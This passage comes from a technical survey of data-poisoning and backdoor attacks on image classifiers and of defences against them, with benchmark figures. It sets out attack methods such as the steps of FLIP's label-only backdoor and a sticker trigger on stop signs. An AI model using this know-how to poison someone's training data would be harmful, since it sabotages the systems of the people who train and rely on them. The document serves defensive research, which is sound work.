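A single poison failed when all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network were trained. The early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The attack therefore used about 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, made from different base pictures. Each had a faint copy of the target blended in, which made the poisons hard to separate from the target. This raised the success rate to about 60% for getting a bird classified as a dog. With airplanes as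 targets and frogs as bases, the rate was 53% for random airplanes and 70% for those the network was least confident about. However, the network started from weights already trained on clean pictures and trained for only ten more epochs, which is easier to attack than training from scratch.

### Sensitivity to test conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) repeated the Poison Frogs attack, which they call feature collision, and three others under changed conditions, with 100 trials each. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in a set-up close to the original. The rate fell to 51% when training included random crops and flips, as most image training does. It fell to 7% when they flipped the target photograph from left to right, so the attacker needs to know exactly which photograph the classifier will receive. Feature collision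 and two of the other attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against a network with a different design from the one used to make the poisons.

Some of the "clean" labels were also doubtful. The objective above discourages visible changes but doesn't limit them. One feature-collision poison began as a picture of a cat and ended up unrecognisable, so an annotator who saw only the altered image would have little reason to label it "cat". The convex polytope method, which surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, covered a picture of an airplane in heavy noise.

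For a fairer comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues limited every change to 8/255, the usual limit for unlearnable examples. They poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and 250 of the 100,000 pictures when training from scratch on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives success rates in percent. "Known" and "unknown" refer to whether the attacker had the victim's network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, known | CIFAR-10, transfer, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
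| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0 |

Bullseye polytope also surrounds the target with poisons but keeps it near their centre. In gradient matching, training on the poisons shifts the network in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would.

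Several of these attacks barely worked. A network with 95% accuracy puts about 0.6% of pictures into any given wrong class without any attack, so success rates of 1% or 2% on CIFAR-10 mean very little. When networks were trained from scratch, gradient matching was the clear exception. It did better still in the 2026 experiments in *SAGE*, succeeding 75% of the time on CIFAR-10 under the same limit. Much of the difference is probably because the attacker in *SAGE* knew the design of the victim's network, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over three designs, only one of which the attacker knew.

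### Some pictures are much easier targets

An average success rate also hides large differences between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used gradient matching to try to get classifiers to mislabel each of 100 CIFAR-10 plane images as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials per combination of image and class. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded in every trial for 59% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

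To predict which pictures would be easy targets, they trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs each and recorded every network's answer after each epoch. A picture's score is

(number of correct answers) / (100 networks × 40 epochs).

A high score means that networks learn the picture early and rarely change their answer. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 planes with the highest scores, compared with 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. Attacks on a car with a score of 0.999 succeeded 22% of the time, and attacks on a car with a score of 0.68 succeeded 90% of the time. A network's confidence at the end of training did not distinguish hard targets from easy ones. In attacks that pushed planes towards "bird", two groups of planes both had final confidence above 99%, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the group with high scores and 91% of the time on the other.

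A clean network already misclassifies some of the low-scoring pictures, which may inflate the 93.83%. The effect should be small, at most about 11 points, because a misclassified plane is assigned to only one of the nine wrong classes.

A bigger concern is that the score can be a weak predictor outside the extremes. In a random sample of 200 planes, its correlation with gradient matching's success rate was only −0.14, so it explained about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.51. TinyImageNet showed no consistent pattern, and in one test the high-scoring pictures were easier targets, with an attack success rate of 66% against 25% for the low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that 500 training pictures per class were too few for the networks to learn the classes properly.

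The size of the poison budget also matters. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 96% for high-scoring dogs and 99% for low-scoring dogs. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26% and 66%.

The choice of wrong class also matters. Xu and colleagues measure the smallest single training step that would make a clean network assign the target to that class. For ships, the step averaged 0.119 for the wrong class that was hardest to reach (67% success) and 0.085 for the easiest (93%). The pattern was reversed for horses, so this measure is also only a rough guide. Both measures are most useful to an owner who already knows which pictures need protection, such as the faces of a few senior staff.

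### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration of a backdoor. They copied some of the MNIST training digits, brightened one pixel in the bottom-right corner of each copy, and changed its label. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to relabel one digit as another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points from a baseline of 0.5%. When the bright pixel was present, the networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the chosen digits.

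They then moved to a more realistic task, finding and classifying road signs in 8,612 pictures from car-mounted cameras. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The attacker wanted stop signs with one of these triggers to be classified as speed-limit signs. The table gives percentages.

| Trigger in the training set | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits |
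| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The attack also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Average accuracy changed by at most 3 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points. Testing each class separately might therefore have given the owner a hint that something was wrong, although each row describes a single network, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

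The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the later layers on clean Swedish road signs. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor.

In BadNets the attacker trains the network for the victim and can adjust the training settings, but an attacker who controls only the data can often plant a backdoor too. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 stamped and relabelled pictures to CIFAR-10, about 0.5% of the training set. For most of the triggers they tried, the attack success rate was above 90%, and clean accuracy stayed at 92–93%, the same as without the attack. Two less conspicuous triggers, each a single coloured pixel, had success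 rates of 74% and 83% with 250 pictures, and 90% and 92% with 500.

Very large web collections are vulnerable to the same attack. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) studies CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with the written class names. The researchers poisoned collections of 3 million and 15 million captioned pictures, and none of the resulting models was significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

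### Backdoors with correct labels

In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call backdoor attacks that change labels, such as BadNets, dirty-label, and those that don't, clean-label. A clean-label attacker who wants trucks stamped with the trigger to be classified as "deer" puts the trigger on training pictures of deer and leaves their labels unchanged.

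A network is unlikely to learn a trigger that is simply stamped on pictures of deer, because it can recognise the deer without it. The clean-label backdoor that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested therefore also makes the deer harder to recognise, so that the trigger is easier to learn than the deer's own features. The hidden-trigger version uses feature collision, altering pictures of deer until their features match those of stamped trucks, so the trigger appears in no training picture.

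Neither did well in the 2021 benchmark, but newer clean-label backdoors are much stronger. *SAGE* reports attack success rates of 90–94% for four of them when 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set is poisoned.

### Which poisons look like labelling mistakes

A stamped truck labelled "deer" has the same fault as a truck that an annotator mislabelled by accident, since the label doesn't match the picture. A truck that an attacker has altered to resemble a deer in feature space has the right label. The table shows how a person, a network trained only on trusted pictures, and a network trained on the suspect set would probably classify each example.

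| Training example | Person | Trusted network | Network trained on the suspect set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck labelled "deer" by mistake | wrong label | truck | truck at first, "deer" once memorised |
| Stamped truck relabelled "deer" | wrong label | truck | "deer" from early in training |
| Truck altered to collide with a deer, labelled "truck" | right label | perhaps deer | truck |

Someone checking labels by eye could therefore find the stamped trucks, take them for ordinary mistakes and correct them. That would remove their contribution to the backdoor without anyone realising there had been an attack.

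Software for finding annotation errors may do worse than the person. Confident learning scores each picture with a network that never trained on it, but that network trained on other stamped trucks. It has probably learned to predict "deer" from the stamp, so its prediction will match the false label.

A person reviewing the clean-label poison has no label error to correct. A trusted network's prediction may still differ from the label, because the attacker designed the picture to have the features of a deer. This only happens if the trusted network computes features similar to those of the network the attacker used.

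### A loss that falls too fast

Mislabeled examples tend to have a high loss early in training, but backdoored examples often have a low loss. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that in nine attacks on image classifiers, the average loss fell much faster on backdoored examples than on clean ones. In six of the nine attacks, the average loss on backdoored examples was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster when the attack was stronger or a larger share of the training set was poisoned.

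The trigger is a shortcut like the ones in unlearnable examples. A white square in the corner always looks the same, so a network learns it faster than it learns real deer, which differ in pose, background and lighting. Removing the images with the highest loss would therefore tend to keep the poisoned images and discard difficult clean ones.

Removing the images with the lowest loss isn't reliable either, because the reported losses are averages and some backdoored examples still have a high loss. The method in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* first widens the loss gap between backdoored and clean examples. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), it then isolates suspicious low-loss examples in the early epochs and later trains the network to unlearn them. Several newer methods refine this separation.

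### Spectral signatures

Most other detectors analyze features. If 95 real deer and five stamped trucks share the label "deer", the network uses different cues to classify each group, and the two groups may lie apart in feature space.

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, looks for the direction that separates them:

1. Train a network on the suspect set, and record the feature vector R(x) of every picture.
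2. For each label, subtract the average vector R̄ of the pictures with that label.
3. Find the direction v along which these vectors vary most.
4. Score each picture by ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², remove the highest scores, and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose the features of the 100 "deer" have a variance of 1 in every direction within each group, and the trigger moves the stamped trucks 12 units along one direction. This adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 6.8 to the variance in that direction, making it much larger than in any other. The average moves 0.6 units toward the stamped trucks, leaving them about 11.4 units away, so a stamped truck scores about 11.4² = 130 and a typical deer scores about 1.

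Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is the poisoned share of the label. In the example, this guarantee requires a distance of at least 11 units. The required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks, and would be 24.5 units if only 1% of the "deer" were stamped trucks.

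On CIFAR-10, one round of removal left at most seven of 500 stamped pictures in the training set. With 250 stamped pictures, it usually left few or none, but it left 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the attack success rate was within two percentage points of the rate for a network trained without the trigger. The method did not work on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between pictures hides the trigger.

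The method also discards many clean images. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method removes 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisons from every class. For an assumed maximum of 250, it removes 3,750 CIFAR-10 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. This did little harm to accuracy, but it makes an image's removal weak evidence that anyone tampered with it.

Clean-label backdoors can defeat the method. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) mixed 100 poisons with 700 clean pictures and gave the detector the class to examine. The detector found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes and about half of them for one pair. The paper attributes the misses to how little the poisons' features differed from those of clean pictures.

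### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures can also fail when clean pictures vary a lot. Suppose the deer in the example stand against such different backgrounds that their features have a variance of 25 in a direction other than the trigger's. The total variance in the trigger's direction is only 7.8, so the method would pick out deer with unusual backgrounds instead of stamped trucks.

SPECTRE, a method from 2021, corrects for this. It estimates the average and spread of the clean pictures using a method that a small share of poison can't distort much, then rescales feature space so that clean pictures vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variance of 25 shrinks to 1, while the variance along the trigger's direction stays at 7.8 and becomes the largest. SPECTRE then ranks pictures by how far they lie along the directions with unusually high variance.

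*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean pictures of house numbers but could not do so on CIFAR-10, and that its accuracy on a third dataset never exceeded 50%. The tests involved dataset distillation, which condenses a training set into a much smaller set of artificial pictures, so they are weak evidence of how well SPECTRE works on ordinary photographs.

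### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) divide the pictures in each class into two groups. They compress the outputs of the network's last hidden layer to a few dimensions and run k-means, an algorithm that splits points into a given number of compact clusters. In their experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned examples landed in a different cluster from the clean ones.

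K-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the method needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves. A cluster smaller than the largest share that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned is suspicious.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the other one. A score above about 0.10–0.15 suggests that there really are two groups.
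- **Retraining.** Train a new network without the suspicious cluster, and use it to classify the pictures in that cluster. Divide the number that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label. A result below 1 suggests poison.

If the new network classifies 30 pictures from a cluster of 500 "deer" as deer and 450 as trucks, the ratio is 30/450 = 0.07, and the attacker probably started from pictures of trucks. The person in charge can check by looking at a mosaic of the cluster's pictures. In one experiment with road signs, the mosaic for a cluster labelled "speed limit" was full of stop signs with sticky notes on them.

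Images mislabelled by accident could fail the same tests. If an annotator labelled a folder of 450 trucks as deer, the trucks might well form a small, tight cluster with a ratio far below 1. The mosaic would then be the best evidence that the mislabelling was accidental, because the trucks would have no sticker in common.

The clusters also need to be far enough apart. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

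### Deep k-NN

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta et al., 2019) presents a detector for targeted attacks, which have no trigger to make the poisoned pictures cluster. For each training picture, the detector finds the k pictures nearest to it in feature space, and removes the picture if their most common label differs from its own.

Suppose 50 poisoned pictures of trucks surround the photograph of a deer, and the other pictures nearby are ordinary deer. With k = 101, the neighbours of each poison include at most 49 other poisons labelled "truck" and at least 52 pictures labelled "deer", so the majority label is "deer". In general, k should be more than twice the number of poisons.

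In tests on feature collision attacks with k = 5,000, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones, and every attack failed. A simpler method that removes the images furthest from their class average found 395 of the 800.

The vote among neighbouring images fails if poisons outnumber real pictures of the target's class. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that most poisons then pass the test and the attack still works. The same can happen if the target belongs to none of the training classes, because it has no correctly labelled neighbours to outnumber the poisons.

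Deep k-NN found far fewer poisons in the SAGE experiments, between 19 and 219 of 500 depending on the attack. Those attacks strictly limited how much each pixel could change, which probably kept many poisons closer to their own class. This fits the bullseye polytope results, where Deep k-NN found 65 poisons at a limit of 8/255, 176 at 16/255 and 219 at 22/255.

The Deep k-NN defense cut the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack from 95–100% to 0–20%. It may have removed the poisoned images closest to the target, which probably contribute most to the attack's success.

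### SAGE and its 22 verified pictures

These detectors all rely on assumptions about what poisoned images look like. *SAGE* instead starts from images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it needs two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in total.

Twenty-two pictures are too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares pictures instead. The researchers first train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to place pictures of the same class close together. They then give each unverified picture i a poison score,

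score = Σⱼ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ),

where simᵢⱼ is the similarity between its features and those of verified picture j, gⱼ is 1 if j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. They remove every picture that scores 0.5 or more.

For example, if τ is 10 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean pictures, its score is 2e⁹/(2e⁹ + 20e⁶) = 0.67, so the picture is removed. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.7, its score would be 0.21 and it would be kept.

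The researchers tested SAGE on feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, with 500 poisons in the CIFAR-10 training set. On average, it found at least 480 of them and removed 769 to 995 images, so between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. At most one attack in 20 still succeeded. EPIC, another method, which drops images with isolated gradients, matched SAGE on some attacks but removed about 20,000 images in the gradient-matching tests.

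When the victim trained from scratch, clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%. Losing 2% of the training images should not lower accuracy by five points. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with every other defence in that comparison, so part of the drop may be due to a difference in how the researchers retrained the networks.

SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors. Narcissus computes a trigger that pushes images strongly towards the attacker's class, and the three Wicked Oddities attacks select which images of that class to add a trigger to. The table shows attack success rates (%) after each defence.

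| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narcissus | 91 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90 | 27 | 89 | 90 |
| Wicked-Blended | 94 | 46 | 94 | 56 |
| Wicked-SIG | 94 | 34 | 94 | 76 |

Activation clustering worked better than SAGE against Narcissus, though with lower clean accuracy (90% against 93%), and had almost no effect on the other three attacks. SAGE helped in every case, but the triggers still worked on 27–46% of pictures, which is enough for a usable backdoor.

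On TinyImageNet, SAGE found about half of the 250 poisons and cut the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack from 30% to 10%. With 20 trials, that is a drop from six successes to two, which could easily be chance.

SAGE's performance depends heavily on which pictures are verified. With clean examples from every class, it needed two confirmed poisons and wrongly removed around 200 clean pictures. With randomly chosen clean examples, it needed about five and wrongly removed 1,500–2,200.

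Finding those two poisons may be the hardest part. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered pictures and correct labels. If 1% of a training set is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poisons they see, they would have to examine about 1,400 pictures to find two. They would also need a way to rule out false alarms. Obtaining the 22 verified pictures could therefore take far more work than checking 22 pictures, unless an investigation into a known attack has already found some poisons.

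SAGE also relies on the remaining poisons resembling the confirmed ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this might make them less effective. The researchers have not tested SAGE against such poisons, or tested what happens when an expert certifies a poisoned picture as clean.

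## Attacks made only of wrong labels

Backdoors and clean-label poisons usually alter the training pictures, even if the change is too faint to see. When an attacker can change only labels, each poisoned example is an ordinary photograph with a wrong label, just like an annotation error. The defender can therefore only look for wrong labels and check whether they form a pattern.

### Random flips and chosen flips

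Early research on label flipping used support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) cites a study in which randomly flipping 40% of the labels was enough to degrade them. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites work from 2012 in which a small number of flips did severe damage. It also describes an early defence that assumed each label was equally likely to be flipped, independently of the others, though an attacker has no reason to choose labels that way. Goldblum and colleagues add that well-chosen flips harmed even classifiers trained to resist bad data.

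Flipping labels with no particular target tends to do modest damage that ordinary testing reveals. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping 5% of MNIST labels lowered the accuracy of a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) by about half a percentage point, and that of linear classifiers by more.

Flips aimed at one class can do far more harm to that class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested this with sound recordings of vehicles instead of pictures. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training set, made the classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so getting every truck wrong could lower accuracy by at most about three points. Accuracy did not fall at all, which suggests that the clean classifier was already poor at trucks. Testing each class separately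 would expose this attack.

### How FLIP plants a backdoor without touching a picture

Wrong labels can also create a backdoor, even though no training picture contains the trigger. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) does this with a method called FLIP. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants the classifier to label trucks as deer when the picture has faint stripes. The stripes change each colour value by at most 6/255.

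In outline, FLIP works in three steps:

1. The attacker privately trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, using striped trucks labelled "deer", and saves copies of it during training.
2. The attacker looks for labels on the *clean* pictures that would make a training step change the network in nearly the same way as the striped trucks did. At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
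3. The attacker ranks the pictures by how strongly the mixture favours a wrong class over the right one, and gives the highest-ranked pictures that wrong class as their label.

The victim then trains on clean pictures with the altered labels. This can work because each training step depends on both the pictures and the labels, so carefully chosen wrong labels can shift a network's weights in much the same direction as pictures containing a trigger would.

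When Dey and Islam repeated the attack with 1,500 flipped labels, or 3% of CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 classified 99.7% of striped trucks as deer. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

Jha and colleagues also compared FLIP with relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer. All figures are percentages except the number of labels.

| Labels changed | Random trucks: clean accuracy | Random trucks: attack success | FLIP: clean accuracy | FLIP: attack success |
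| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 91.7 | 7.7 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 16.2 | 90.7 | 99.4 |
| 1,500 | 90.0 | 23.0 | 89.9 | 99.8 |
| 2,500 | 87.6 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 5,000 | 83.0 | 94.9 | – | – |

At the same number of flips, the two attacks lower clean accuracy by almost the same amount, so it can't be used to tell which one took place. The 94.9% in the last row is hardly evidence of a backdoor. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training trucks, so every one of them was labeled "deer", and the network would call trucks deer with or without stripes. These errors also explain why accuracy fell by about ten points, since a tenth of the test pictures are trucks.

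The random attack resembles what Diochnos calls malicious classification noise, where the examples are chosen at random and an adversary sets their labels. When the attacker could also choose the pictures, attack success at 1,500 flips rose from 23% to nearly 100%. If both the pictures and their wrong labels were random, the same 3% error rate would label only about 17 trucks as deer and would probably have almost no effect on how striped trucks are classified.

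An attacker cannot find the best pictures to relabel just by choosing those that look most like the trigger. When Jha and colleagues relabelled the trucks whose pixels best matched the stripes, attack success reached only 32% with 1,500 flips.

### Where FLIP is weaker

Attack success depends heavily on the trigger. With 1,500 flipped labels, small patches in the four corners worked as well as stripes, but a trigger of three coloured pixels reached only 30% success. Attack success with stripes was 70% on VGG-19, an older and larger network, and 57% on TinyImageNet.

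The attacker also needs to know most of the training pictures. Attack success was 92% with access to 60% of them, but fell to 22% with access to 20%, no better than relabelling random trucks.

Researchers disagree about whether the attacker must know the victim's network. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLIP depends heavily on this knowledge and fails on harder datasets. But in Jha and colleagues' tests, labels designed for ResNet-32 had a 98% success rate on the larger ResNet-18. Success fell to 40% when the victim instead retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained network. Xu and colleagues also tested a harder attack. They tried to make the network assign pictures from every other class to the target class, whereas Jha and colleagues tried this only with trucks.

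Their own method, GCB, avoids FLIP's main difficulty by using a trigger that already occurs in some of the pictures, such as a certain background colour. The attacker relabels the pictures that show it most clearly. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.5% of the pictures outside the target class, about 225, gave 97.9% attack success and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The backdoor is less convenient to use than a sticker, though, because the attacker has to pass each test picture through an image generator and supply the picture's true class.

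Labels can also come from a "teacher" network instead of people. An ordinary backdoor in the teacher did not carry over to a student network trained on clean pictures, and the attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time. Jha and colleagues then used a version of FLIP to design the teacher's probabilities, and the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, even when each label was mostly correct.

### Checking labels with a network that never saw them

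Most backdoor detectors examine features from a network trained on the suspect data. These features are poorly suited to finding wrong labels, because training has already changed them to fit those labels. Jha and colleagues observed that the features of the relabelled trucks moved closer to those of the deer as training went on.

In October 2026, Dey and Islam tested how much this matters. They changed only the network that supplied the features, keeping the labels and detectors the same, and then retrained the victim model to see whether the backdoor was gone. One source of features was DINOv2, a public network trained on unlabeled web images. They froze it, so the suspect labels could not affect it.

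They used two main scores. The *neighbour score*, based on the Deep k-NN vote, is the share of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours whose labels differ from its own. Suppose a truck relabelled "deer" has 17 neighbours labelled "truck" and three labelled "deer". Its score is 17/20 = 0.85. In the poisoned network's features, however, the same truck may lie among deer and other relabelled trucks. If 18 of its neighbours are labelled "deer", its score is only 0.10 and its label looks correct.

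The *prototype score* compares each picture with the average feature vector of each class:

score = (similarity to the best-matching class) − (similarity to the labelled class).

If the relabelled truck has a similarity of 0.96 to the average truck and 0.28 to the average deer, its score is 0.68. A deer image that is more similar to the average deer than to the average of any other class scores zero.

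Relabelled trucks also distort the average they are compared with. If a fifth of the "deer" are really trucks, the "deer" average moves towards trucks, and the score in this example could fall to about 0.46. Dey and Islam therefore calculate each class's average, drop the 20% of its images furthest from that average, and recalculate it. The 20% cut-off is close to the actual share of poison in the target class, which was about 19% for truck to deer and 23% for dog to cat. They did not try other cut-offs, but the score worked nearly as well without this step, so the choice probably mattered little.

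The table shows how well the scores found the 1,500 flips. AUPRC would be about 0.03 for a random ordering.

| Source of features | Neighbour AUROC, dog to cat | Neighbour AUPRC, truck to deer / dog to cat | Prototype AUPRC, truck to deer / dog to cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.967 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
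| ResNet-32 trained on clean labels | 0.995 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The last row is a control, since a defender with clean labels would not need to check them. ResNet-32's features worked better than DINOv2's when it was trained on clean labels, so fitting the poisoned labels must have caused the problem.

Frozen features don't help every detector. When dogs were relabelled as cats, activation clustering, which doesn't compare pictures with their labels, had an AUROC within the target class of 0.903 on the poisoned network's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's. The poisoned network has learned the trigger, which apparently sets the relabelled dogs apart, and DINOv2 hasn't.

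### How many good pictures each defence deletes

Jha and colleagues had already shown that SPECTRE cuts FLIP's success rate on truck to deer to 1.7%, and they recommended using it. Dey and Islam confirmed this result and also measured how many correctly labelled pictures SPECTRE deletes. The table shows how many each method deletes to catch 90% of the flips.

| Method | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
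| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype score on DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reaches 90% |
| Loss of the poisoned network | 14,382 | 29,393 |

"Never" means the method missed more than 10% of the flips even after deleting half of every class. SPECTRE does much better when it is given the class the attacker chose. With that information, it finds 83% of the dog-to-cat flips while deleting 1,739 good pictures, which is roughly competitive with the prototype score.

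A defender can't stop at exactly 90%, because that requires knowing which labels are wrong. For the retraining tests, Dey and Islam counted the pictures with a neighbour score above 0.5, then used the prototype score to choose that many pictures to delete. A defender using this method needs both scores.

| Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
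| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
| Truck to deer, prototype score | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dog to cat, prototype score | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

In the truck-to-deer attack, the prototype score removed the backdoor and recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. In the dog-to-cat attack, it left attack success at 24.3%. A network trained on clean labels classifies 6.1% of striped dogs as cats, so the attack accounts for about 18 of the 24.3 percentage points.

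The frozen-feature check is also faster. Checking and then retraining took 1.08 times as long as one ordinary training run. SPECTRE took twice as long as an ordinary run, because the defender must first train a network on the suspect data.

### A better detection score and a worse model

Confident learning is the standard method for finding annotation errors, which makes it a natural choice against wrong labels. Dey and Islam ran it on the same DINOv2 features with held-out probabilities, and deleted the same number of pictures for each method. The results for dog to cat are below.

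| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour score | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.5 | 53.6 |
| Neighbour score, finer scale | 0.971 | 0.424 | 90.7 | 56.9 |
| Prototype score | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.7 | 23.0 |
| Prototype score, outliers dropped | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.0 | 25.7 |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.6 | 67.3 |

Confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the recommended prototype score (0.959 against 0.951), yet attacks still succeeded 67.3% of the time with confident learning, compared with 25.7% with the prototype score. On truck to deer, the success rates were 51.3% with confident learning and 0.2% with the prototype score. Confident learning also had a slightly higher AUROC on car to truck.

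The main reason is that AUROC covers the whole ranking of 50,000 pictures, while the defender deletes only about the top 5%. AUPRC depends more on the top of the ranking, and the prototype score had a higher AUPRC on all four pairs of classes that Dey and Islam attacked.

Dey and Islam conclude that detection scores in general can't substitute for retraining. Their evidence is strong against AUROC but more mixed against AUPRC. The finer neighbour score had a higher AUPRC than the plain one and left a slightly stronger backdoor, as did the prototype score with outliers dropped. But these differences are about three points, which is about how much repeated training runs on this pair varied. Confident learning and the plain neighbour score are a better example, because they had almost the same AUPRC but left 67.3% and 53.6% attack success. Some flips probably contribute more to the backdoor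 than others, and neither AUROC nor AUPRC accounts for that.

### Why dogs and cats are harder to protect

Some photographs of dogs lie among photographs of cats in feature space. If an attacker relabels one of them "cat", most of its neighbours have the same label, so its neighbour score stays low.

Dey and Islam counted these pictures for every ordered pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For dog to cat, they took each dog, pretended its label was "cat", and checked whether at least half of its 20 neighbours were labelled "cat". This was true of 265 of the 5,000 dogs. The count was zero for 29 of the 90 ordered pairs, including truck to deer.

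| Pair | Unnoticeable flips available | AUPRC of prototype score | Attack success after defence (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 0.2 |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 24.6 |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 24.4 |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 24.3 |

The defence removed the backdoor in the pair with a count of zero and left about a quarter of the attack in the other three. Among those three, the count did not predict attack success, which was almost the same with 72 unnoticeable flips as with 265, although the flips became harder to find. The evidence that a count of zero means safety is weak because it comes from only one pair.

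The attacker also has more options than the count of 265 suggests, because relabelled dog images that lie close together make one another look normal. An attack can also work with few flips. When dogs were relabelled as cats, the prototype score must have left at least 150 of the 1,500 flips in place. In Jha and colleagues' truck-to-deer tests, FLIP reached 12% attack success with 150 flips and 55% with 300.

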